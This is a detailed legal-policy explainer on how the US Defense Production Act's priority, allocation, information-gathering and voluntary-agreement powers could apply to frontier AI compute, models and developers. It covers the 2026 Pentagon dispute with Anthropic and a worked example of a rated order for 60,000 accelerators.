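# The Defense Production Act and Frontier AI: What the US President Can Compel, Coordinate and Not Reach

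## What the Defense Production Act is and why it is discussed for AI

The Defense Production Act of 1950 ("the Act", 50 U.S.C. 4501 and following) is a US federal law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. It allows the government to require suppliers to fill its orders first, direct where scarce goods and services go, demand information from firms, help pay for new production, and shield competitors from antitrust law while they work together. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War and has renewed it more than fifty times. Most of it will lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it again.

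The Act comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence because a few private firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. The government may want to obtain those models or to speed up, steer or stop their development. Joe Biden already invoked the Act in a 2023 order to make developers share safety test results. The news agency AP reported that in February 2026 defence officials under Donald Trump warned Anthropic that they might use the Act to use the company's products more broadly without its consent. How far the Act would support such demands depends on which of its powers the government uses. Some powers compel firms, while others only offer money or legal protection, and each has its own conditions.

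### From seven titles to three

When the Korean War broke out in June 1950, Harry Truman's administration no longer had most of the economic powers that the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942 had given the government during the Second World War. Much of that authority had lapsed after 1945. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a history for the Congressional Research Service, traces the Defense Production Act, which took effect on 8 September 1950, to those two statutes.

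The U.S. Congress's *Defense Production Act of 1950* originally had seven titles. Title I covered priorities and allocations, Title II requisition of property, Title III expansion of productive capacity, Title IV prices and wages, Title V labour disputes, Title VI consumer and real estate credit, and Title VII general provisions. The Act gave the government a great deal of control over the economy, even though the country had not formally declared war. The historian Paul Pierpaoli, whom Blakemore quotes in an article for History.com, called it "an unprecedented foray into government planning and control".

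As enacted in 1950, Title II let the president requisition equipment, supplies or facilities, but only after determining that they were needed for national defence, that the need could not wait or be met from another source, and that every other way of getting them on fair terms had failed. The government had to pay the owner just compensation. An owner who thought the president's figure too low received 75 per cent of it promptly and could sue for the rest.

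Congress let four of the Act's seven titles lapse. According to the notes to the amended text, the U.S. Congress's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), control of consumer credit ended in June 1952, the price, wage and labour powers at the end of April 1953, and the requisition and real estate credit powers at the end of June 1953. A 2009 law formally repealed the four titles. Section 104 (50 U.S.C. 4514) now prohibits wage or price controls unless Congress first authorises them by joint resolution.

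The Act no longer authorises the government to seize a company. A president who wanted to take ownership of an AI developer or its data centres would need another law. This limit qualifies former Senator Phil Gramm's description of the Act, cited in Schadlow's *Rebooting Defense Production Act*, as "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". The surviving wording is broad, but it covers a firm's orders, resources, records and finances without changing who owns the firm.

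### What the surviving titles do

The Act's power to compel is in Title I, where section 101(a) (50 U.S.C. 4511(a)) lets the president require a firm to accept contracts that he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and to perform them before any others. Employment contracts are exempt. In practice, an agency attaches a priority rating to a contract or purchase order. The supplier must generally accept this *rated order*, fill it before unrated work, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. The main rules are in the Commerce Department's Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS, 15 C.F.R. part 700), under which DO-rated orders take priority over unrated ones, and DX-rated orders take priority over both. Wilful refusal is a crime under section 103 (50 U.S.C. 4513), punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Section 707 (50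 U.S.C. 4557) protects a firm that complies from liability for damages, for example to a customer whose order it has to delay. Section 101(a) also contains a separate power of *allocation*, which lets the president direct how materials, services and facilities are distributed or used across many buyers, rather than give priority to a single order.

Title III lets the government fund production that the national defence needs and the market will not supply in time, though firms can decline the money. Sections 301 to 303 (50 U.S.C. 4531 to 4533) provide for loan guarantees, loans, purchases, advance commitments to purchase, and government equipment in private plants. For purchases and similar support under section 303, the president must ordinarily determine in writing that the item is essential to the national defence, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide it in time without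 help, and that this help is the most cost-effective and practical way to meet the need. The president can waive these requirements in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortfall. Businesses in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia can qualify, as Levin (2025) explained to a House subcommittee in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*.

Title VII contains the Act's definitions, its sunset clause, section 717 (50 U.S.C. 4564), and two powers that bear on AI. Section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the president obtain information by regulation, subpoena or inspection when he needs it to administer or enforce the Act. This expressly includes studies of what American industry can do for the national defence. Section 708 (50 U.S.C. 4558) lets the government sponsor *voluntary agreements* between firms, including competitors, and gives firms that act within an agreement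 a defence against antitrust suits. Firms do not have to join, and the government must first find that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes.

### Who holds the powers

The statute gives nearly all of this authority to the president, who could not exercise it all personally. Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13603* (2012) delegates most of the work to government departments. *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Covington, describes the order as a standing framework rather than an emergency measure, because it settles in advance which official may act and does not require a crisis first.

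The order divides Title I authority among departments by resource: food goes to Agriculture, energy to Energy, health resources to Health and Human Services, civil transport to Transportation, water to Defense, and "all other materials, services, and facilities" to Commerce. The other categories don't mention chips, data centres or software, so on a plain reading these fall to Commerce. But Commerce lets the Defense Department place ratings under Commerce's rules, and Neenan and Nicastro report that the department puts one in virtually every eligible contract.

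Before anyone uses these delegated powers, a secretary must also have determined in writing that the programme being supported is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. The Secretary of Defense makes that determination for military programmes, the Secretary of Energy for energy, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for everything else. A rated order for a military AI system would therefore need a determination from a different secretary than an order for a civilian project such as protecting the power grid.

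Authority under the other titles is less centralised. Any agency that buys for the national defence can use the Title III tools, and any agency head with delegated authority under the order can start a voluntary agreement. The Department of Homeland Security coordinates the use of these powers across the act through the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

Donald Trump changed the energy part of this scheme with two White House orders, both titled *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026). The first, on 13 March, let the Energy Secretary use a special Title I power to maximise domestic energy supplies without going through Commerce. The second, on 8 September, let the Interior Secretary do the same. Neither order mentions AI, but data centres need a lot of electricity, and Covington expects that a lasting shift of energy policy away from Commerce would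 affect their supply chains.

### How often the government uses them

Agencies use the Act routinely. *Defense Production Act* (Russell 2025), testimony from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports over 2.5 million priority ratings in fiscal years 2018 to 2024. The number is approximate because the Defense Department estimated its share from the number of prime contracts it awarded. Nearly all of the ratings were for military programmes. Over the same years, agencies made 222 Title III investments, worth about $3.2 billion, and one loan of $410 million. Allocation orders are rare. GAO found only one, issued in April 2020 for scarce medical supplies such as protective equipment. It was probably the first in about thirty years, since Neenan and Nicastro cite an official report that identified none between the end of the Cold War and 2017.

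Some of the best-known uses of the act were for civilian emergencies, not war. In April 2020, Levin recounts, the health department used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with the carmaker General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. In 2022, the Biden administration invoked Title I again during a nationwide infant formula shortage. After the 2017 hurricanes, FEMA placed 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months for needs such as housing and electrical repairs.

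The energy cases of 2026 are harder to classify. On 20 April Trump signed five determinations that opened Title III support to coal, petroleum, natural gas, the electricity grid and large energy infrastructure. Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action* notes that all five waived the usual preconditions of section 303 and referred to a national energy emergency that Trump had declared in January 2025. By April the United States was also at war with Iran, and fuel prices had surged. A further determination on petroleum followed on 22 October, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, days after Vice-President J.D. Vance said the administration would use the Act to expand a refinery in Texas. The war played a more direct part in June, when Trump delegated the voluntary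 agreement power to the Defense Secretary so that munitions makers could work together on production bottlenecks, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

These precedents show that a president can use the Act without a war. They are much weaker support for using it on AI in unfamiliar ways, because they mostly concern physical goods that somebody already knew how to make, and the dispute was over how much to make, how fast, or who would get them first.

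### What a frontier AI developer has that a government might want

A developer makes a frontier model in a *training run*. Computers process large amounts of text, images and other data, and gradually adjust a very large set of numbers inside the model until it gives useful outputs. The processing capacity this takes is called *compute*, and developers measure it in operations, which are single arithmetic steps. Compute comes from specialised chips in data centres, which a developer may own or rent. It is the most tangible part of the business and looks most like what the Act has dealt with before.

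A training run produces numbers called *model weights*, which for practical purposes are the model. They are stored as a computer file, so anyone who copies them and has suitable chips can run the model without its developer. Many developers therefore keep their weights private and charge customers to send requests to machines the developers control.

A *usage policy* and *safety training* both limit what a customer can do with that access. A usage policy is a set of contract terms, which might, for example, forbid using the model for mass surveillance. Safety training is part of how the developer makes the model, and it causes the model to decline certain requests, whatever the contract says. Lawyers can remove a contract term without changing the model, but to undo safety training, engineers have to produce and test a changed model, and they may not know beforehand how else its behaviour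 will shift. AP made the same distinction in its account of the 2026 dispute, saying the Pentagon might force Anthropic either to drop restrictions from its contract or to adapt the model so that it lacks its built-in limits. In the second case, the government would be ordering a product that the company may never have made.

The table lists six things a government might want and the power it would have to use to get each one. Listing a power does not mean it would hold up in court.

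| What the government might want | For example | Power that would have to carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chips or data-centre time for a government project ahead of commercial customers | Title I: a rated order, or an allocation if many users are to give way |
| A model on different terms | An existing model without some restrictions of the usage policy | Title I: a rated order |
| A retrained model | A version with its safety training changed or removed | Title I: a rated order, for something the developer may not yet make |
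| Safety data | Test results, or records of training runs | Title VII: information gathering under section 705 |
| Joint research | Rival developers pooling work on safety or security | Title VII: a voluntary agreement under section 708, perhaps with Title III money |
| A halt | A stop to a training run | No express power; an allocation of compute away from the run comes closest |

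## Whether AI falls within "national defense", "materials" and "services"

The government can use the powers in that table only for the national defense, and the Act limits several of them to certain categories, such as materials, services or facilities. Section 702 (50 U.S.C. 4552) defines these terms. Congress last changed the definitions that matter for AI in 2009, years before anyone built a frontier model, so lawyers have to apply definitions written for other purposes.

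### What section 702 covers

The table quotes the main parts of each definition from the U.S. Code's *Definitions*.

| Term | What it covers |
|---|---|
| National defense | "programs for military and energy production or construction"; military or infrastructure aid to other countries; "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity"; some emergency preparedness; "critical infrastructure protection and restoration" |
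| Materials | Raw materials, "commodities, articles, components", "products, and items of supply"; also "technical information or services ancillary to the use of" any of these |
| Services | Any effort "needed for or incidental to" building facilities, civil transport, "other national defense programs and activities", or the "development, production, processing, distribution, delivery, or use" of a critical technology item or industrial resource |
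| Facilities | "all types of buildings, structures, or other improvements to real property", except farms, places of worship and private homes; also "services relating to the use of" a building |
| Critical technology | "any technology designated by the President to be essential to the national defense" |
| Critical technology item | "materials directly employing, derived from, or utilizing a critical technology" |
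| Industrial resources | "materials, services, processes, or manufacturing equipment" that a modern defence industrial base needs |

National defence "means" the things on its list, so a purpose outside the list does not count. The definitions of materials and services only "include" the things on their lists, so something unlisted could arguably qualify too. The definition of critical technology is also open, because the president can designate any technology as essential. In 2009 Congress removed the phrase "emerging or dual use technology" from that definition ("dual use" means having both civilian and military uses), but the replacement wording is broad enough to cover such technology.

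The definitions matter more for the allocation power in section 101(a), which applies to "materials, services, and facilities", than for the priority power, which applies to "contracts or orders" without specifying what they must be for. An official placing a rated order will usually still need the definitions, because Obama's 2012 executive order delegates the priority power by type of resource.

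### How "national defense" grew

In 1950 the definition of "national defense" depended on who was acting. It covered "the operations and activities of the armed forces", the Atomic Energy Commission, and any other agency "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned with the national defense" (quoted in Neenan and Nicastro). In 1953 Congress replaced this definition with a list of programmes, and it has added to the list several times since.

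| Year | Amending law | Change to the definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Act of 30 June 1953, chapter 171 | Added construction, military assistance to other countries, and stockpiling |
| 1970 | Public Law 91-379 | Added space |
| 1992 | Public Law 102-558 | Rewrote the section; energy production of any kind now counts |
| 1994 | Public Law 103-337 | Added emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster relief law |
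| 2003 | Public Law 108-195 | Added critical infrastructure protection and restoration |
| 2009 | Public Law 111-67 | Added homeland security, and critical infrastructure assistance to other countries |

Before 1992, the only energy mentioned in the Act's definition of national defence was "atomic energy production", and the notes in the U.S. Code record no change to that definition, in section 702, between 1970 and 1992. Yet Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, and Nadia Schadlow, in the Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, both date the addition of energy to 1980. Congress did link energy to national defence that year, but elsewhere in the Act. Schadlow also counts Obama's 2012 order as a further expansion, but the definition in that order repeats the 2009 wording, and a president cannot widen a statute by executive order.

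The additions since 1994 let the government use the Act where the military has no part. Critical infrastructure means "systems and assets, whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss would have a "debilitating impact on national security", which here includes economic security and public health. Homeland security includes reducing the country's vulnerability to terrorism. So if the government wanted an AI developer to help protect the power grid from a cyberattack, it could call this national defense without involving the Pentagon.

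### Five test cases

Running an existing model for a military command is the easiest case because it is a service, either as the "use" of a critical technology item or as an effort that a defence programme needs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that the government already uses its priority power to buy software and IT services. The only difficulty is the definition of national defence, which since 1953 has referred to military "production or construction" and no longer to the "operations" of the armed forces. A command that uses a model to sort intelligence reports isn't producing or constructing anything, so a government lawyer would have to describe the work as a "directly related activity", which is only a small stretch.

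A data centre also fits the definitions well. The building is a facility, and the chips and servers inside it are products or components, which makes them materials. Computing time that the owner rents out is a service "relating to the use of" the building, even if the customer never goes there. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested that the government might use Title I to get priority access to cloud computing.

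The purpose is harder to establish. A data centre that trains a model for the armed forces serves the national defence. A data centre that runs chatbots for the public doesn't qualify just because it uses a lot of electricity, since "energy production" covers generating power, not consuming it. A data centre may count as critical infrastructure if the country depends on it heavily enough. But "protection and restoration" most naturally means guarding or repairing what exists, so it is a weaker basis for building new data centres.

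For a training run that will produce a general commercial model, the government can best rely on the word "development" in the definition of services. Rozenshtein identifies this as the textual argument for treating the retraining of a model as a service, and it would apply equally to a first training run. But the president would first have to designate frontier AI, or some part of it, as a critical technology. The government would then have to show that the model is a critical technology *item*, and therefore a material, because the Act defines an item as "materials". It could avoid that problem by calling the model an industrial resource, a term that also includes services and processes, but it would then have to show that the defence industrial base needs the model.

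Even then, a company that trains a model to sell to the public is not obviously carrying out a defence programme. The government could reply that the training is directly related to defence because the armed forces will use the model. This is plausible if the military already relies on an earlier version. But if nobody yet knows what the new model will be able to do, the government can only predict that the military will use it, and the training is hard to call "directly" related to defence. The word "development" helps to settle which efforts count as services, but it does not create a duty to develop anything. The government would still need a power elsewhere in the Act to demand those services.

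A copy of model weights is harder to classify than the service of running the model. Weights are a product in the commercial sense, and the words "articles", "products" and "items of supply" do not expressly require a physical object. But the list begins with raw materials, minerals and metals, and courts often read general words in light of the words around them. The definition includes intangible "technical information", but only where it is "ancillary to the use of" some other material. A developer would argue that its weights are not ancillary to anything, because they are the main thing it has made. The government could answer that they are ancillary to the chips that run them, though treating the chip as the product and the model as its instructions would be an odd way to describe what a frontier developer sells.

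Weights also fit poorly with sharing out scarce supplies, since the government could have a copy without the developer losing its own. Officials who only wanted to use the model could avoid the question by ordering the service of running it.

The weakest case for coverage is unpublished research that exists only in employees' heads, such as a researcher's knowledge of which training methods failed and why. This knowledge might be technical information, or a "process" within the definition of industrial resources. Explaining or applying it could be a service, because services include "any effort" of the listed kinds. The Act defines "person" to include an individual, but the priority power exempts employment contracts, so the government could not use that power to make a researcher work for it. At most, it could try to order research services from the company.

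The Act relies on willing people for expertise. Baker cites section 710, which lets the president employ people "of outstanding experience and ability without compensation". Baker also argues that the government could use section 705 to collect information about AI research and predict breakthroughs. That section covers information directly, so the government would not have to argue that knowledge is a material. University researchers are a harder case because the Commerce Department's regulations under sections 101 and 705 contain two definitions of a person, and only one expressly includes academic institutions. Baker thinks the statute's broad definition should prevail, but expects that trying to prioritise academic work could lead to litigation over academic freedom.

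### How much of a limit the definition still sets

Some critics think Congress has added so much to the definition that it hardly limits the president any more. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the Act "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" and argues that administrations of both parties have used it to subsidise favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

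Schadlow is more sympathetic to the Act and wants the government to use it to strengthen the defence industry, but worries in the Hudson Institute report that officials have used it for too many purposes, including fire hoses in California, baby formula and solar panels. Under Obama, the Navy and two civilian departments committed $30 million to commercialising biofuels, which Senator John McCain called an "alarming departure" from the traditional use of the power.

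Mehra turns this complaint into a legal test, under which a shortage in one industry is a matter of national defence only if it has wider consequences for the country's defence. Mehra argues that Trump's 2020 order to keep meat-processing plants open therefore went too far, as did Biden's use of the Act for baby formula, because people could turn to other food and other brands. Mehra makes a similar objection to Biden's 2023 order on AI, whose stated reasons included fraud, discrimination and the displacement of workers, and which, in Mehra's view, treated AI as a speculative future threat.

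The critics are right that the text gives the president wide discretion. Section 101(a) depends on what he deems necessary or appropriate, and the definition of critical infrastructure extends to the economy and public health. NDU Press (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has recently found such broad language too unclear to support major new powers.

The reply is that Congress meant the definition to be broad. The 2003 amendment followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the findings in section 2 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4502) refer to natural disasters and terrorism as well as military conflict. *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (Farber, 2026) points out that the Act treats renewable energy as a defence matter and that one of its findings expressly names solar power, so solar panels are a weaker example of presidents stretching the law. Congress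 may also give public health more emphasis in the definition. A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would do this, among other changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

This reply is persuasive for disasters and infrastructure but less so for AI. None of the amendments to the definition mentions AI, although section 2 does call for the defence and commercial sectors to cooperate on research and development. But when the customer is the military, the government doesn't need the newer parts of the definition. Anthropic was already supplying its model Claude to the Pentagon when their dispute began. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk in February 2026, he allowed six months in which it would keep serving the military, Lawfare reported. A court could find that supporting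 such work is national defence without deciding whether the term also covers civilian goods such as baby formula.

The dispute over breadth matters much more when the government's aim is civilian. If officials feared that a model would help terrorists attack the power grid, they could rely on homeland security or infrastructure protection. If they wanted to limit job losses, nothing on the list would fit well.

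### Reaching AI and authorising a demand

Debates about the Act often confuse whether it applies to AI at all with whether it authorises a particular demand. Rozenshtein treats these as separate questions. Biden's 2023 order makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act does not apply to AI, but it does not make every demand on a developer lawful. Biden used only the Act's power to gather information, and Trump has since rescinded the order.

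Few dispute that the Act can cover AI. Baker concluded in 2021 that it "applies to the constellation of technologies known as AI". Even Mehra, who thinks Biden exceeded the Act, describes ways a president could lawfully use it for AI.

The second question depends on which section the government invokes, because section 702 grants no powers. If a court accepted that model weights are materials, the president could try to direct their distribution under the allocation power, but he still could not requisition them. Even if retraining a model counts as "development", the government would have to show that section 101(a) allows it to order something the company does not already supply.

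Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, says in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that the government has never used the Act to make a company produce something the company considers unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. That history is evidence about what the government can demand, but not about whether a model is a material or running one is a service. The government's case is strongest when it asks only for priority on a service that a developer already sells, on the usual terms.

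## Putting government orders for chips, compute and models first

Applied to AI, the priority power in section 101(a)(1) could mean that a chip company ships to the government before its commercial customers, that a cloud company gives the government computing time first, or that a developer runs the government's requests to its model first. Rozenshtein calls this queue-jumping, because the government gets the same product as everyone else, only sooner. CustomsMobile's *Title 15* reproduces the relevant DPAS rules as of May 2025.

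### From rating to delivery

Under DPAS, the Commerce Department authorises other departments, called Delegate Agencies, to put priority ratings on their orders. Each rated order must support an approved programme. Russell counted 50 such programmes in March 2025, including weapon systems and the national stockpile of medical supplies. A private company can rate its own purchases only if it is filling a rated order or has official permission. An AI developer therefore can't use DPAS to get chips ahead of its rivals just because it thinks its work matters to national security.

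A rated order must contain four things:

- The rating itself, which is DO or DX followed by a symbol for the approved programme. DO-A1, for example, is a DO order for military aircraft.
- A delivery date. "Immediately" and "as soon as possible" don't count.
- The signature of someone authorised to place rated orders.
- A statement that the order is rated and that the supplier must follow DPAS.

The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order. Emergency orders can shorten this to as little as six hours after a disaster, or 12 hours if one is imminent. The supplier must normally accept, and it can't charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable unrated order. If it can't deliver by the date in the order, it must offer the earliest date it can manage. It can't refuse because it is busy with unrated work. It can refuse in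 some cases, including when it does not supply the item or the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. These exceptions matter most when the government wants a changed model.

An agency can also add a rating to an order it has already placed, and the supplier must give the order preference from the day it receives the change. The health department did this with an order for respirator masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Pentagon could likewise raise an existing cloud contract from DO to DX without negotiating a new one, although the supplier could treat the change as a new order if it significantly altered the supplier's schedule.

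A rating passes unchanged through every tier of suppliers. In the example DPAS gives, a company making a navigation system under a DO-A3 order must order the semiconductors as DO-A3 too. The company can use the rating to buy packaging, services, parts that go into the product, and supplies for maintenance and operation. It generally needs specific authority to use the rating for production equipment or to expand a plant.

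This distinction could matter a great deal to an AI developer that accepts a rated order to train a model for the Pentagon. The developer could pass the rating on to a cloud company, because computing time is a service it needs to fill the order. If it instead bought accelerators (chips specialised for AI) to train the model in its own data centre, those chips would look more like production equipment, and the developer would probably need separate permission. Electricity would be a further problem because it falls under the Energy Department's separate priorities system.

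Ratings also sometimes fail to reach lower-tier suppliers. Members of the National Defense Industrial Association told Russell's team that this happened partly because vendors did not know they had to pass the ratings on. The risk grows with the number of companies between the government and the part it is short of.

### How suppliers rank competing orders

The table shows how DPAS ranks orders, and when a supplier must turn down the delivery date in a new one.

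| New order | Takes preference over | Supplier must not accept a date that would delay |
|---|---|---|
| DO | Unrated orders | DO or DX orders it has already accepted |
| DX | DO and unrated orders | DX orders it has already accepted |
| Directive from Commerce | Any order, including DX, as the directive specifies | Not applicable: the directive sets the order of work |

A higher rating changes the schedule only if the supplier can't otherwise meet every date. A company with a DO order due on 3 June and a DX order due on 15 July doesn't have to reschedule either if it can fill both on time. If it can't, the DX order goes first, even though it is due later.

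Two orders of the same rank can conflict after the supplier has accepted both, for instance because a shipment of chips arrives late. The supplier then fills the order with the earlier delivery date first, even if it received that order second. If both are due on the same day, the order it received first takes priority. A supplier that still can't resolve the conflict asks Commerce for help, and a customer who objects to having its order moved back can do the same.

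### How common the two ratings are

The Defense Department placed about 2.1 million, or roughly 300,000 a year, of the 2.5 million ratings that Russell counted over seven fiscal years. The Energy Department placed 412,204, all but four of them through the agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Homeland Security placed 1,536, Health and Human Services 82 and Commerce 13. Because the Pentagon routinely rates its procurement contracts, a DO rating does not mean that anyone considers a purchase urgent.

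DX ratings are much rarer, and within the Pentagon only the Secretary of Defense can approve one. The Department of Defense (2022) list, updated that December, has 16 entries, including the Trident, Minuteman III and Sentinel nuclear missiles, the B-2 bomber, missile defence, and the president's aircraft and helicopters. None is identifiably an AI programme, but three appear only under code numbers such as "Program 390", so outsiders can't tell what they cover. The Navy's procurement rule, *Subpart 5211.6*, lists mostly the same programmes and has no entry for AI either.

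The evidence on software, cloud and IT services is less direct. Rozenshtein says the Pentagon's routine use of ratings extends to software and IT, so its contracts for cloud services should carry DO ratings too. But Russell gives no separate figure for them, and the examples are mostly aircraft, ships and missiles. It is also unclear how often a rating changes anything. FEMA officials told Russell's team that agencies generally can't see whether a company had to delay other customers' orders. So there is good precedent for rating an IT contract, but very little public evidence that the government has used a rating to take computing capacity from commercial customers.

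### The proposal to give AI a DX rating

In November 2024, a congressional advisory body proposed using the higher rating for AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems that match or exceed human abilities across all cognitive domains. It was the first of the report's 32 recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report. The Commission wanted Congress to do two things in particular:

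- fund the programme and let the executive branch sign broad, multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies
- direct the Secretary of Defense to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem"

The wording of the second request doesn't quite match how DPAS works. A rating attaches to an order that supports an approved programme, not to a whole category of goods. A DX rating for AI would therefore need a defined programme, and would cover only that programme's orders and the purchases needed to fill them, not a company's purchase of the same chips for a commercial chatbot. The Secretary can already approve DX ratings, so Congress would mainly have had to add money and contracting authority.

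The Commission left most of the project's design to the executive branch. One of its members, Michael Kuiken, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the project would have to run through contracts with AI companies. He said the Apollo programme and the original Manhattan Project had also run through contracts with industry.

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thought this was far too little for such a large proposal. In *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, Ball pointed out that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seemed to appear nowhere else in the report of almost 800 pages. The Commission had not said who would lead the project, whether the leading companies would have to merge, which technical approach they would follow, or whether their many foreign employees could take part. Ball also doubted that the United States would win a race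 run by government command, since China might find it easier to build power plants and concentrate its chips in one place. A journalist writing in The Obsolete Newsletter accused the Commission of calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

Ball's description of what a DX rating would do is more debatable. Ball wrote that the government would be first in line for every AI chip that Nvidia sells, every AI chip in the big cloud companies' American data centres, all the models of companies working on AGI, and even electrical transformers. A rating could reach all these kinds of goods and services. But DPAS forbids agencies to use rated orders to get more than they need, or earlier than they need it. That rule would meaningfully limit a programme with a fixed design, but only weakly limit an open-ended race to AGI, because officials could almost always argue that they needed more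 compute.

Axios also asked the commissioners about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken accepted that there were risks to confront along the way, but said he would rather the US government had the technology than the Chinese government. That is a reason to care who builds AGI first, but it doesn't address the danger he was asked about. Humans could lose control of AGI under either government, and a race could increase that danger by leaving less time for safety work.

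Two years later, there is no public sign that Congress has funded the programme or that a Secretary of Defense has approved the rating. The Commission has kept pressing Congress, and in November 2025 it asked for a sweeping initiative to keep the country ahead in quantum technology and AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Another of its 2025 recommendations, on the race in AI and other advanced technologies, is in a classified annex, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

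The Trump administration has put more emphasis on using models that companies already make. The Naval Postgraduate School newsletter *Issue 286* (2026) summarises a memorandum in which the president told military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI faster. Congress may also make the Commission's plan harder to carry out. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House bill to renew the Act would let the president use priority ratings only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Competition with China would qualify only if the president first declared an emergency over it.

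### A hypothetical order for 60,000 accelerators

The quantities and prices in this hypothetical example are invented. Suppose the Secretary of Defense has approved a DX rating for a military AI programme, and the Pentagon orders 90 days' use of 60,000 accelerators from an American cloud company. Each accelerator can perform 10^15 operations a second but averages only 40 per cent of that, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

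- Operations per second: 60,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2.4 × 10^19
- Seconds in 90 days: 90 × 86,400 = 7,776,000
- Total: 2.4 × 10^19 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 operations

This is enough for a very large training run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the government's order would provide roughly nine times as much. That would also exceed the 10^26 operations at which Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for extra scrutiny of a model.

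**Who has to wait.** Suppose the company has 100,000 accelerators, of which 10,000 are idle, 15,000 are doing DO-rated work for the Pentagon, and 75,000 are serving commercial customers. The company can use the idle machines first, but it must take the other 50,000 from commercial customers because DO orders also take preference over unrated ones. Those customers lose two-thirds of their capacity for three months. One of them might be an AI developer halfway through a training run. The rating doesn't determine which commercial customers lose capacity, so the company would have to choose. Section 707 would protect it from those customers' claims for damages.

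If the company had already accepted other DX orders for the same machines, it couldn't accept dates that would delay those orders, and would have to offer the Pentagon a later start.

**What the government pays.** The order covers 60,000 accelerators for 24 hours a day over 90 days, or 129.6 million accelerator-hours. If the company charges commercial customers $2 an hour for a comparable contract, the Pentagon pays about $259 million. The company can't add a surcharge for the disruption, and the rating doesn't entitle the Pentagon to a discount. DPAS doesn't compensate the displaced customers for their lost time.

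**Which companies can refuse.** The result would also change if the accelerators belonged to a developer that used them only for its own work. Unless Commerce directs otherwise, DPAS lets a supplier reject an order for something it provides only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of production it sold in that period, whichever is greater. So a developer with 100,000 accelerators that had rented out 10,000 of them could refuse most of the Pentagon's order. A priority rating therefore gives the government much easier access to a cloud company's machines than to a developer's private data centre.

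**What the government does not get.** The Pentagon can use the machines for 90 days but doesn't own them. It also doesn't get the weights of any model that other customers have trained or stored there, or any say in what those customers research. To use its 1.9 × 10^26 operations, it would need its own training code and data, and engineers who know how to run a job of this size.

A rated order for an existing model would have similar limits. The developer would process the Pentagon's requests before other customers', but would still run the model on machines it controlled and keep the weights. The Pentagon would get answers sooner, or at busy times when other users could not get any. The rating would not give the Pentagon the right to choose what the developer trained next.

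### Where the extra capacity comes from

The order in the example does not increase the country's supply of accelerators. Except for the 10,000 that were idle, the Pentagon gets all of its accelerators at the expense of commercial customers. Those customers are likely to include American AI developers, whose lead over China the Commission wanted to protect. The order therefore speeds up the country's AI research only if the government's project makes better use of the accelerators than the work it displaces.

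A rating on new chips has the same effect further up the supply chain. Commerce could require Nvidia to ship accelerators to a government project first. But other companies manufacture Nvidia's chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and Title I applies to companies in the United States. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, so a buyer that loses its place in line usually has few alternatives. A large government order might encourage suppliers to expand, whether or not it is rated, but a rating doesn't fund new factories. The government would have to fund those with Title III subsidies and loans, or with other money.

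Ratings also become much less useful when too many buyers have them. A DX rating for AI would give a data centre's orders the same priority as those for nuclear missiles, and put them ahead of all the military's DO-rated work. This could be harmful when weapons are also scarce. CBS News cites an April 2026 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which found that the United States may have used more than half its stock of four critical munitions in the war with Iran. Missile makers don't generally need the same accelerators as AI developers, but the two could compete for other electronic parts or for electrical equipment. A missile maker with a DO rating would then have to wait behind the AI programme.

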